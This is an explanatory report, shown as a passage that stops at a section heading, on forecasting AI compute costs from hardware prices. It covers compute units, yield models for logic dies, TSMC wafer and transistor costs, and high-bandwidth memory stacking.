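# Forecasting the Cost of AI Compute from Hardware Prices

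## Units of compute and the three prices attached to them

The cost of AI compute is what developers and users spend on the calculations needed to train and run AI models. It is the field's largest expense. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists. Nearly all AI computation runs on accelerators, such as Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU, which are chip packages built for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models need.

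Forecasting the cost of AI compute from hardware prices means projecting what a unit of computing power will cost in future years from the prices of the processed silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that go into an accelerator. Better manufacturing lowers that cost, since denser chips and fewer defective ones give more computing power for the same money. For years, chip performance rose faster than chip prices, so each generation gave more speed per dollar. That was still true in late 2026, but wafers, memory, packaging and rented chips were all getting more expensive at the same time, so it is risky to assume the past trend will continue.

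A forecast of compute cost is dollars divided by computing power, and people who quote one often define neither. Two figures for "the price of compute" can differ widely because one author counts 4-bit operations and another counts 8-bit ones, or because one uses the cost of making a chip and the other uses the price a customer pays for it.

### The parts of an accelerator

The arithmetic happens on the logic die, a piece of silicon that a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs) cuts from a round wafer 300 mm across. One accelerator can hold several. The B200 has two, each about as large as the printing equipment can expose at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Logic dies hold little memory, so the designer places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. In a B200, the dies and the stacks exchange up to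 8 terabytes of data per second, which requires far finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board has. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, provides that wiring with CoWoS, a process that joins the dies and the memory in a single package. The package then goes onto a board that supplies its power and connects it to neighbouring packages.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators. TSMC fabricates nearly all of their logic dies and controls almost all CoWoS capacity. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM, the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC for assembly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a data set on who uses how much of each part, describes logic wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in production, all in tight supply since 2023. TSMC and the three HBM makers therefore set most of the component prices that a forecaster needs.

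Nvidia and AMD sell finished accelerators to outside customers. Google and Amazon have mostly kept theirs to use themselves and to rent out through their cloud services, though Google and its manufacturing partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly. People in the industry often call any accelerator a GPU, because Nvidia's chips descend from graphics processors.

### Counting compute

The usual measure of an accelerator is its peak speed, the number of additions and multiplications it could perform each second if every arithmetic unit stayed busy. Makers quote it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and current chips reach thousands of trillions. Peak speed has to be given with a number format, because an accelerator works faster on less precise numbers. Halving the bit width, the number of binary digits used to store each value, roughly doubles the speed. *Chip Specifications*,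 a table the research firm SemiAnalysis keeps for its benchmarks, lists the B200's peak as 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit.

Total Processing Performance, or TPP, removes most of this ambiguity by multiplying speed by bit width. For the B200 it comes to 36,000 in all three formats. The measure comes from US export law, where the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set it out to decide which chips need a licence. Written out in full, it is

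TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit width

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because makers count each such step as two operations. The Bureau gave an example: a chip reaches its threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the formats give different totals, the highest one counts. The measure has lasted. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security used a limit of 21,000 when it eased licensing for some exports to China, and added a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

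The 2023 rule also requires speeds for dense calculation, and anyone copying numbers from a data sheet should use those too. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, and Nvidia often lists speeds with it turned on. It lists a board of eight B200s at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 9,000 trillion per chip, which is twice the dense rate. For 4-bit operations, Nvidia lists both speeds. With sparsity, a board of eight B200s is as fast as a board of eight of the newer B300s, but without it the B300 board is 50% faster. Taking a speed from the wrong column can therefore hide a generation's improvement or show one that doesn't exist.

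Peak speed also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have identical arithmetic speeds, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory against 80 GB and moves data to and from it 43% faster. Buyers pay for that difference, but FLOP/s doesn't measure it. Epoch AI has tried to account for memory with its Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly). A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the assumed workload as requests that each have 262,000 tokens of text already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. On this index, a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large racks, has eight times the capacity of an H200, though its 8-bit speed is only two and a half times as high. The index is also a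 calculated figure, and when Epoch checked it on the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

Renters measure compute in GPU-hours, each being the use of one accelerator for one hour. A GPU-hour is a unit of time, so the amount of computing it represents depends on the chip. An H100 can perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁸ dense 8-bit operations in an hour, and a GB300 about 18 × 10¹⁸. If the price of a GPU-hour stayed the same while customers moved from H100s to GB300s, the price per 8-bit operation at peak throughput would fall by about 60%.

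Analysts often convert different chips to H100-equivalents so they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates how many accelerators each designer has shipped, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. By this measure, Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

### How the unit changes the trend

Epoch argues that the choice among these units seldom matters, since speed usually doubles when bit width halves. Nvidia's move from the GB200 to the GB300 is a large exception, because it raised the 4-bit speed without changing the others. The table lists SemiAnalysis's speeds for one accelerator, in trillions of dense operations per second.

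| Accelerator | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP, highest value | Approximate purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | $37,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | $42,000 |

The prices come from Epoch AI's figures on what each dollar of chip spending bought. Epoch prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and puts the GB200's TPP per dollar at 1.76 times the H100's and the GB300's at 2.33 times. Dividing the H100's price by its TPP of about 15,800 gives its price per unit of TPP, and dividing that result by 1.76 and 2.33 gives the prices for the GB200 and GB300.

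A dollar spent on a GB300 buys 32% more compute than a dollar spent on a GB200 when compute is measured in TPP or 4-bit speed. It buys about 12% less when compute is measured in 8-bit speed, because the price rose and the speed did not. The GB300 is no better than the GB200 in H100-equivalents. These comparisons use the same hardware and prices and differ only in the unit of compute.

Epoch finds that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in its data by the last quarter of 2025, so part of that growth comes from counting 4-bit arithmetic at full value. Developers who still train at 8 or 16 bits did not get that part of the gain. It will also be hard to repeat, because formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and Epoch sees little or no room to go lower.

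Compute grows faster when the unit takes account of memory. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the combined 8-bit speed of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6 times, while their capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times, according to Epoch AI's index *AI chips*. A forecaster who used FLOP/s alone would be much too pessimistic about the cost of running agents.

### Production cost, purchase price and rental price

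Production cost is the cost of making one accelerator. Its main component is the bill of materials, the itemised cost of the logic dies, the HBM, the CoWoS packaging, and smaller items such as the board and final assembly. Designers do not publish the bill of materials, so outsiders estimate it from component prices and assumptions about yield, the share of parts that work. Wafer and memory prices directly affect production cost.

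Purchase price is what the buyer pays for the finished accelerator. It consists of the production cost plus the designer's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after that cost. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about $53 billion of components in 2025, and its estimates of spending on accelerators that year add up to about $196 billion. The spending total includes some Chinese chips, and the component total includes parts for accelerators not yet shipped, but the figures suggest that components make up roughly a quarter of what buyers pay. Because the margin is so large, purchase prices can move in the opposite direction from component costs.

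Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay a manufacturing partner, so Epoch records their "price" as the production cost plus the partner's margin, which is usually lower than Nvidia's. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much TPP per dollar as a GB300. Only part of that lead comes from the chip itself, because an outside customer would probably pay more than Google does, as Epoch acknowledges. A shift in spending towards companies that make chips for themselves could therefore account for part of any apparent fall in the price of compute.

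Anyone quoting a purchase price also needs to state what equipment it covers. Epoch's figures cover the accelerator module alone, but Nvidia's customers often buy something larger. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, an environmental data sheet, describes a board with eight B200s, to which a server maker adds cooling and other components. Nvidia also sells a complete server with eight B200s and two Intel processors. The server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, of which the accelerators account for about 8. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators and 36 processors. Dividing the price of a server or rack by its number of accelerators gives a "price per GPU" that includes all this other equipment, so it will look high compared with a module price.

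Rental price is what a customer pays for a GPU-hour. The seller is usually a cloud company that has to recover the cost of its accelerators, servers, networks, electricity and buildings before the hardware goes out of use. Rents also depend on scarcity. When demand exceeds supply, the owner of a three-year-old chip can raise the hourly rate even though the chip costs no more to make than it did three years ago. In the long run, rents have to cover hardware prices, because companies won't keep buying accelerators to rent them out at a loss, but hardware prices have little effect on rents from month to month.

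Which of the three prices to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. A company that designs its own chips cares about production cost, a cloud company about purchase price, and a start-up with no hardware about rent.

### Contract, list, spot and leaked prices

A forecaster may see each of these quantities as a contract, list, spot or leaked price. A buyer and a seller agree on a contract price privately for a stated volume or period. Outsiders seldom see it, and it can stay fixed for months while the market moves. A list price is the one the seller publishes, whether or not anyone pays it. It is easy to collect, but a large enough discount makes it meaningless. A spot price is for a single purchase or short rental with immediate delivery. It responds quickly to a shortage but may reflect only a small share of trade. A leaked price is one that journalists or analysts report from unnamed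 sources. The label describes how the price became public rather than the type of deal, and a leaked price is often a contract price.

Data sets have to mix these types because most accelerators have no single list price. Epoch works from reported transactions, statements by executives and the value of large orders, and takes a geometric mean where it has only a range. It prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, but gives every other chip one price for its whole life, which leaves out later price cuts and spot prices.

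### From wafer to hour

TSMC charges a chip designer for each wafer. Dividing that charge by the number of working dies on the wafer gives the cost of one logic die. The dies are then packaged with HBM stacks, and some packages fail, which raises the cost of each working one. Adding a board and final assembly turns the package into an accelerator and completes the production cost. The designer's margin on top makes the purchase price. Server makers add processors, switches and cooling. The server's owner spreads what it cost over the hours it will run, adds the cost of electricity, the building and staff, and rents it out by the hour at the market price.

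## Logic dies: wafer price, yield and transistor density

TSMC sells wafers, but an accelerator needs dies, and some of the dies on every wafer fail. The cost of one working logic die is therefore

cost per working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

Nearly all chip cost models use this expression, including *CarbonPATH* (2026), a method for comparing AI chips built from several dies. The expression gives one component of production cost, including TSMC's profit. The wafer price used is usually a leaked price or an analyst's estimate.

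### Dies per wafer

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so some positions near the edge hold only part of a die. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use the standard approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ π(D/2)² ÷ A − πD ÷ √(2A)

Here D is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the area of a die in square millimetres. The wafer's area divided by the die's area, π(D/2)² ÷ A, is the number of dies that would fit if none were lost at the edge. The correction, πD ÷ √(2A), is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, so it subtracts one die for each diagonal's length of edge.

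Each of the B200's two logic dies measures about 800 mm², and TSMC makes them on 4NP, a version of its N5 node. Using the full 300 mm wafer diameter, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. TSMC can't use the outermost few millimetres of the wafer, so Epoch AI's data set on chip components allows for a 3 mm strip around the rim. That reduces the diameter to 294 mm and the result to about 62 dies.

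Large dies waste more of the wafer. For 800 mm² dies, the edge correction removes 27% of the dies that the usable area could otherwise hold, compared with about 10% for 100 mm² dies. The formula is an approximation, since the true count depends on the die's proportions and how the foundry lines up the grid, but an error of one or two dies in 62 is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

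### Yield models

Dies fail because of tiny flaws, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire. Defect density, D₀, is the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the die's area, A, in square centimetres gives the average number of fatal flaws per die, λ = D₀ × A. An 800 mm² die covers 8 cm², so its λ is 8 × D₀.

If flaws fall independently of one another, the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of a die having none is

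yield = e^(−λ)

In 1964 the engineer B. T. Murphy found that this formula greatly underestimated the yield of large chips. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan explain in *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* that this happens because flaws cluster. Ten flaws that land on the same die ruin one die instead of ten, so clustering leaves more dies intact than an even scatter with the same average number of flaws.

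Murphy's remedy was to let λ vary from place to place and to average e^(−λ) over its possible values. He assumed a triangular distribution, running from zero to twice the average with its peak at the average, which gives

yield = ((1 − e^(−λ)) ÷ λ)²

Later researchers replaced the triangle with a gamma distribution, a more flexible curve, and arrived at the negative binomial model:

yield = (1 + λ/α)^(−α)

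The cluster parameter α sets how unevenly flaws are spread. Small values mean heavy clustering, and as α grows the formula approaches Poisson's. Bogdanov and colleagues put typical values between about 0.3 and 7 and consider clustering negligible above 4 or 5. When α is 1, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 + λ), an older model named after the engineer R. B. Seeds.

### What a B200 die costs

In its estimate of the B200's production cost, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield of 60%, within a range of 40% to 70%. About 37 of the 62 candidate dies on a wafer work, so each working die costs almost $460 and the two in a B200 cost around $920. Without defects, each die would cost about $275, so defective dies account for 40% of the cost of a working one.

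*Sangam* (2025), a paper on a competing accelerator design, estimates that the single 814 mm² die in Nvidia's H100 costs about $486, close to the $468 that Epoch's assumptions would give. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both figures are calculated from assumed wafer prices and yields.

The defect density implied by a 60% yield depends on the yield model. The table shows this density for four models and the effect of halving it. The last column shows the yield of the same 800 mm² die at a fixed defect density of 0.10 per cm².

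| Yield model | Defects per cm² implied by 60% yield | Yield when that density halves | Cost per die after halving | Yield at 0.10 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.064 | 77% | $355 | 45% |
| Murphy | 0.067 | 77% | $357 | 47% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 0.073 | 76% | $361 | 51% |
| Seeds (α = 1) | 0.083 | 75% | $367 | 56% |

A forecaster who already has a yield can use any of these models, since they all estimate that halving the defect density saves $92 to $104 per die. The choice matters more when only a published defect density is available, because at 0.10 defects per cm², Poisson's formula gives a cost of $613 per die and Seeds's gives $495.

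Further reductions in defect density save less. Under Poisson's formula, halving the defect density a second time raises the yield to 88% and cuts the cost of the die by another $42. While the wafer costs $17,000, better yield cannot bring an N5-class die below $275, a one-time saving of at most 40% from Epoch's central estimate. The wafer price has no such limit in either direction, and every $1,000 added to it adds $27 to the cost of the die.

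### Why not make smaller dies?

Yield falls steeply as die area increases, so two small dies are cheaper than one large die of the same total area. At the same wafer price and defect density, a wafer holds about 137 dies of 400 mm², with a yield of 77%. Two of these dies would cost $320, compared with $460 for one 800 mm² die.

Some of that saving is lost because the pieces need circuits to connect them. Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, modelled such designs and assumed that these circuits take up 10% of each piece's area. If the two dies grow to 440 mm² to make room, they cost about $366, and the saving falls from 30% to 20% before any extra packaging cost. Feng and Ma found that splitting saves the most on advanced nodes, where, on their 2022 assumptions, defects made up more than half of the manufacturing cost of a single 800 mm² chip at 5 nm. They also found that the benefit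 of further splitting shrinks quickly, with a move from three pieces to five cutting the cost of defects by less than a further 10%. Assembly can also fail, and the good dies in a failed package are usually lost.

### Selling dies that are partly broken

The formulas above count a die as working only if it has no fatal flaw. But an accelerator's logic die consists mostly of one arithmetic core repeated many times, so the designer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the die. Cost therefore depends on the effective yield, the share of dies with enough working cores to sell.

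*Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) estimates effective yield by simulation. The simulation scatters random defects over a die, counts the cores that still work and can reach one another, and accepts the die if there are enough. A simpler calculation shows how much accepting dead cores can lower the cost. Suppose identical cores cover 80% of an 800 mm² die, a defect in a core disables only that core, and a defect anywhere else ruins the die. At 0.064 defects per cm², the average die has 0.41 defects in its cores and 0.10 elsewhere. There is a 90% chance of no defects outside the cores and a 99% chance of at most two inside them. If the designer accepts up to two dead cores, the effective yield is about 90%, and a sellable die costs $307, compared with $460 if every core must work. Losing two cores slows a 70-core die by 3%.

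These proportions are illustrative, but they show that a quoted yield is ambiguous, since it may be the share of perfect dies or of sellable ones. If Epoch's 60% is the share of sellable dies and the designer tolerates two dead cores, the defect density would have to be about 0.21 per cm², twice what TSMC reported for N5 in its first year of volume production. N5 has had years to improve since then, so $460 is more likely to be too high than too low for a designer that sells partly disabled dies. Data sheet speeds already reflect the disabled cores, so subtracting them again would count the loss twice.

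### Yield learning

Defect density is high when a foundry starts a new node and falls as its engineers find and remove the causes of failure, a process called yield learning. A forecast must account for how fast this happens, because the wafer price and the yield both change over a node's life and move the cost of a die in different directions.

Published defect figures are scarce, and the best are for older nodes. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, reported from a TSMC event that N5 had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² in August 2020, soon after volume production began, and that TSMC expected to go below 0.10 in the next quarter. N7 had reached 0.09 three quarters after its own start. N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same stage of production, which Cutress attributed partly to a newer form of lithography that replaces four printing steps with one, leaving fewer chances for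 error.

Under Poisson's formula, a defect density of 0.10 to 0.11 per cm² would have given an 800 mm² die a yield of 41% to 45% in 2020. At that year's rumoured wafer price of $16,000, each working die would have cost $577 to $624. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is $460, so the cost of the same area of N5 silicon may have fallen by 4% to 6% a year, entirely because of better yield. The evidence for this is weak, because Epoch's yield range of 40% to 70% corresponds to defect densities of 0.115 to 0.045 per cm², and a yield of 40% would mean no improvement since 2020.

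Higher yields could reduce the cost of a die further. For a mature 28 nm process, Du and colleagues assume 0.03 to 0.05 defects per cm². If N5 reached that level, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 67% to 79% and cost $350 to $411 at a $17,000 wafer price. Wafer price rises could offset that saving. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* (2025) relays a report that TSMC would charge 10% more in 2026 for wafers carrying large AI processors, with smaller rises for smartphone chips and CPUs. After a 10% rise, TSMC would have to raise the yield from 60% to 66% to keep the cost of a B200 die at $460, which means removing about a fifth of the remaining defects.

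The public defect density curves for N3 and N2 have no numbers. In April 2025 TSMC showed a chart of defect density against time to mass production for several nodes, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025). TSMC said that N2's defect density two quarters before mass production was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage. The article is more cautious, saying that N2 started with more defects than N5 had, then improved steeply, at much the same pace as N3. The chart is useful for comparing nodes, but it gives no values to use in a yield formula.

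TSMC attributes the pace of learning mainly to volume and variety, since more wafers and more kinds of chip expose more problems. By that reasoning, N2 should improve quickly. It entered mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TSMC said in spring 2026 that its yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) reports, from the same presentation, that TSMC expected N2's first-year output to be 45% higher than N3's. TSMC also expected shipments of dies larger than 500 mm² to have grown sixfold between 2022 and 2026, which gives it far more practice with dies of the size accelerators use. These are a supplier's statements to its customers, however. They also concern the rate of improvement, so N2 could still have a lower yield than N3 has today.

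A high yield on a test chip doesn't show that an accelerator will yield well, because the test chip is smaller. TSMC tests new nodes on blocks of memory, because memory is dense and its faults are easy to locate. According to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, the average yield of N2's 256-megabit test chip rose from about 35% in April 2023 to about 70% in March 2024. It later passed 90%. But 256 megabits of memory take up only about 7 mm² on N2. If the whole chip were that small, a 90% yield would mean about 1.6 defects per cm², and practically no 800 mm² die would work. Real test chips are larger because they also carry other circuits, so the actual defect density would be lower.

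### Density and the memory that stopped shrinking

Each new node fits more transistors on a square millimetre, but the gains have shrunk. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives N7 three times the logic density of N16. The abstract of TSMC's N2 research paper, on its *Logic* page, gives N2 more than 1.15 times the chip density of the 3 nm node. Logic density covers only the circuits that calculate, while chip density covers a typical mixture of circuits, so the two ratios measure the slowdown only roughly.

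One reason is SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die that holds the data the arithmetic units are working on. Its basic unit, the bit cell, measured 0.021 µm² on both N5 and N3E, the version of N3 that most customers adopted. It was only slightly smaller on the original N3, at 0.0199 µm². WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) calculates the effect on a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The chip would measure 255 mm² on N16, with SRAM covering 17.6% of it, and 56 mm² on N5, with SRAM covering 22.5%. On N3 it would measure about 44 mm², and SRAM would cover nearly 30% because it would stay the same size as on N5 while the rest of the chip shrank.

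Overall density from N5 to N3 therefore rises by a factor of 56/44, or 1.27, for this mixture. In general, if a share s of the die's area stays the same size and the rest becomes g times denser, the whole die becomes denser by

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/g)

WikiChip's figures imply that the non-SRAM part of the chip became 1.38 times as dense between N5 and N3. If that happened again at the next node and SRAM did not shrink, the overall density gain would fall from 1.27 times to 1.25 times, because SRAM now takes up more of the die. Each node that fails to shrink SRAM therefore reduces the benefit of the next one, especially for accelerators with a lot of on-chip memory.

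Reports disagree about whether N2 ended the stall in SRAM cell scaling. Before TSMC presented its paper, Tom's Hardware reported that the bit cell had shrunk to about 0.0175 µm². *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) covered a more detailed presentation that TSMC gave two months after the first, and put the cell at 0.021 µm², the same as on N5. Both give about 38 megabits per mm² for complete blocks of memory. In the later presentation, TSMC attributed the 10% gain over the previous node to transistors that leak less, which lets one wire serve 512 cells instead of 256 and reduces the area of the control circuits around the cells. The later account is the better guide because it explains the gain without a smaller cell. Such a gain is also harder to repeat than a smaller cell would be.

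TSMC's roadmap includes modest density gains after N2. TSMC (2026) announced N2U, a refinement of N2 due in 2028 with 1.02 to 1.03 times the logic density of its predecessor, and A13, due in 2029, which takes up 6% less area than its predecessor, A14.

### Cost per transistor

A denser wafer makes transistors cheaper only if its price rises by less than its density. With equal yields,

change in cost per transistor = wafer price ratio ÷ density ratio

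From N5 to N3, wafer price and transistor density rose by similar ratios. Rumoured wafer prices at launch were $16,000 for N5 and $18,000 to $20,000 for N3, a ratio of 1.13 to 1.25. Dividing this by WikiChip's density ratio of 1.27 gives a cost per transistor 2% to 12% lower on N3. Before N3E went into production, SemiAnalysis had judged the density gain to be at best slightly larger than the rise in wafer cost.

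For N2 the answer depends on which leaked prices are right. The leaks roughly agree on the price of an N2 wafer but differ on N3. TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) reported in September 2025 that an N3 wafer cost about $20,000 and that an N2 wafer would cost at least 50% more, or over $30,000. A month later, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) compared that rumour, which EE Times had repeated, with a report from Investor.com, whose supply-chain sources said N3 wafers were selling for $25,000 to $27,000 and N2 wafers for about $30,000.

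If an N2 wafer costs $30,000 and TSMC's density ratio of 1.15 holds, cost per transistor is the same on N2 and N3 when an N3 wafer costs about $26,000. The reported N3 price of $20,000 therefore implies a clear rise in cost per transistor from N3 to N2, while the reported range of $25,000 to $27,000 implies almost no change.

The reported prices can be checked against TSMC's accounts. TSMC discloses the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each node, from which Epoch AI calculates N3 revenue of about $25.6 billion for 2025. Epoch also cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that TSMC shipped about 1.185 million N3 wafers that year, which implies an average price of about $21,600 per wafer. For the average to be $26,000, TSMC would have had to ship 17% fewer wafers than SemiAnalysis estimated. This favours the lower report, but SemiAnalysis may have used an assumed price to estimate the number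 of wafers, which would make the check partly circular. The average can also be well below what a new customer pays, since prices depend on volume, the variant of N3 and the contract terms.

The table shows the cost per transistor on N2 relative to N3 at each price. TSMC says N2 offers either 15% more speed or 30% less power than its 3 nm predecessor. The last column adjusts the comparison for faster transistors, assuming a designer takes the full speed gain.

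| N3 wafer price | N2 wafer price ÷ N3 wafer price | Cost per transistor on N2 | Cost per transistor, adjusted for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.50 | 30% higher | 13% higher |
| $21,600 (average implied by revenue) | 1.39 | 21% higher | 5% higher |
| $25,000 | 1.20 | 4% higher | 9% lower |
| $27,000 | 1.11 | 3% lower | 16% lower |

The most defensible estimate is that the cost of a transistor rises by around 20%, most of which a designer can recover by making the chip faster. Choosing lower power instead leaves the chip no faster but reduces the operator's electricity bill, a saving that production cost does not include.

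All of these figures assume equal yields, but new nodes usually have lower yields than mature ones. If N2 had 0.10 defects per cm² and N3 had 0.064, an 800 mm² die would yield 45% on N2 and 60% on N3, which would raise the cost per working transistor on N2 by a further 34%. This difference could matter as much as the dispute over prices. It should shrink as N2 matures, so part of the extra cost of N2 is temporary.

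Wafer prices are unlikely to lower costs in the same way. In the past a node's wafers often became cheaper with age, but TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) describes TSMC as raising prices every year, and the press has already reported rises for 2027. Tom's Hardware lists a rumoured wafer price of $45,000 for A16, the node after N2, and a chip density only 1.07 to 1.10 times that of N2P, an improved N2. If N2P wafers cost the same as N2's, an A16 transistor would cost 36% to 40% more than an N2P transistor. The rumoured price dates from before A16 reached production, and designers who buy A16 will be paying mainly for its lower power consumption.

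### Where the speed of new accelerators comes from

Accelerators have become much faster while density gains have slowed, so most of the speed must have come from elsewhere. An accelerator's speed is the product of three things: its silicon area, the number of transistors on each square millimetre, and the number of operations that each transistor contributes per second. The architecture, the clock speed and the number format determine the last of these. Dividing the cost of the silicon by the speed gives

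silicon cost per operation = cost per working mm² ÷ (transistors per mm² × operations per transistor)

Doubling a chip's silicon area doubles both its speed and its fabrication cost, so a larger chip is more powerful but its computing is no cheaper.

Most of the performance gain from the H100 to the B200 came from more silicon area. Total Processing Performance (TPP) rose from about 15,800 to 36,000, a factor of 2.28, while silicon area rose from one die of 814 mm² to two of about 800 mm², a factor of 1.97. Both chips use the N5 process family, and the remaining factor of 1.16 comes from refinements of the node, a different clock speed and a better layout of the arithmetic units. At the same wafer price and yield, the silicon for one unit of TPP therefore costs about 14% less in a B200 than in an H100.

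Lower precision adds a gain that TPP, by design, does not count. A developer who moves from 8-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on a B200 gets about 4.5 times as many operations per second. Larger chip area contributes a factor of about 2, the shorter number format another 2, and the remaining changes 1.16. The shorter format needs almost no extra silicon, so it halves the silicon cost of an operation, provided the developer's model still works well with 4-bit numbers. The GB300 is an even clearer example of a design change, because it uses the same node as the GB200 and improves only on its 4-bit speed.

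TSMC's plans suggest that silicon area per accelerator will keep growing. The company measures its packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area its printing machines can expose at once. Its largest package now in production measures 5.5 reticles, and for 2028 it plans one of 14 reticles, with room for about ten large logic dies. Such an accelerator could have five times the B200's silicon and would be faster in proportion even if the dies were no better. A forecaster who extends the trend in speed per accelerator and treats it as a trend in cost would leave out the cost of the extra silicon.

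Transistor density has improved slowly. Multiplying WikiChip's figure of 1.27x for N5 to N3 by TSMC's 1.15x for N3 to N2 gives a 1.46x gain over the five years between N5's volume production in 2020 and N2's in late 2025, or about 8% a year. TPP per dollar of purchase price more than doubled between Nvidia's H100 and GB300 with little of this density gain, since every chip in that sequence used the N5 family.

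Moving to a newer node would bring that density to accelerators but raise the cost of each die. An N2 wafer at $30,000 costs 76% more than the N5-class wafer in Epoch's estimate and holds 46% more transistors. With a yield of 60%, an 800 mm² die would cost about $810 on N2 instead of $460. Logic dies made up only about 13% of spending on accelerator components in 2025, so this increase would raise the cost of the finished accelerator by a smaller percentage.

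## High-bandwidth memory: the largest and least predictable component cost

Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of accelerator designers' component spending by the last quarter of 2025. Designers have put more HBM beside each logic die, and memory makers now charge more per gigabyte. The price is harder to forecast than the quantity. In mid-2025, buyers were negotiating lower HBM prices for 2026, but by late 2026 TrendForce expected the average price to more than double in 2027.

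### How memory makers build a stack

DRAM is the working memory in phones, PCs and servers, and DDR5 is the current standard type for servers and PCs. DDR5 usually sits on a separate module, connected to the processor by relatively few wires. HBM is also DRAM, but its chips are stacked. In HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B200 and B300, more than 1,000 wires connect each stack to the logic die, so the stack can deliver data quickly even though each wire is fairly slow. Only two edges of the logic die have room for memory, so makers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

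*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how high-bandwidth memory is made. The maker etches narrow vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and data between layers. The maker then grinds the wafer thin enough to expose the vias, adds tiny metal bumps to both faces, and stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, which handles the traffic between the stack and the accelerator. SK Hynix melts all the joints in a stack at once, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, which takes longer.

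Every joint can fail, and one bad joint usually wastes the whole stack. If each joint succeeds with probability q and the stack has n DRAM dies on its base die, then

stack yield = qⁿ

With a 99% success rate per joint, 92% of 8-high stacks work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. At 98%, the figures are 85%, 78% and 72%. Real yields probably fall faster with height than these percentages do, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a fault. Taller stacks also need thinner dies, which warp and break more easily, because the industry standard limits stack height. The limit was long 720 micrometres, which 12 layers nearly filled. It is now 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard wafer, which leaves room for 16 layers.

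Patel and colleagues think makers lose more dies before stacking than during it. Each die has to pass power up to the layers above it and run at full speed while its neighbours heat it, so dies that might be good enough for an ordinary memory module can fail as HBM. Yields have improved since the newest generation, HBM4, entered production. Wang and Chen put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 50% in November 2025 (*Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia, targets early 2026 shipments*). A year later, SK Hynix said its HBM4 yield had passed its target.

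### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

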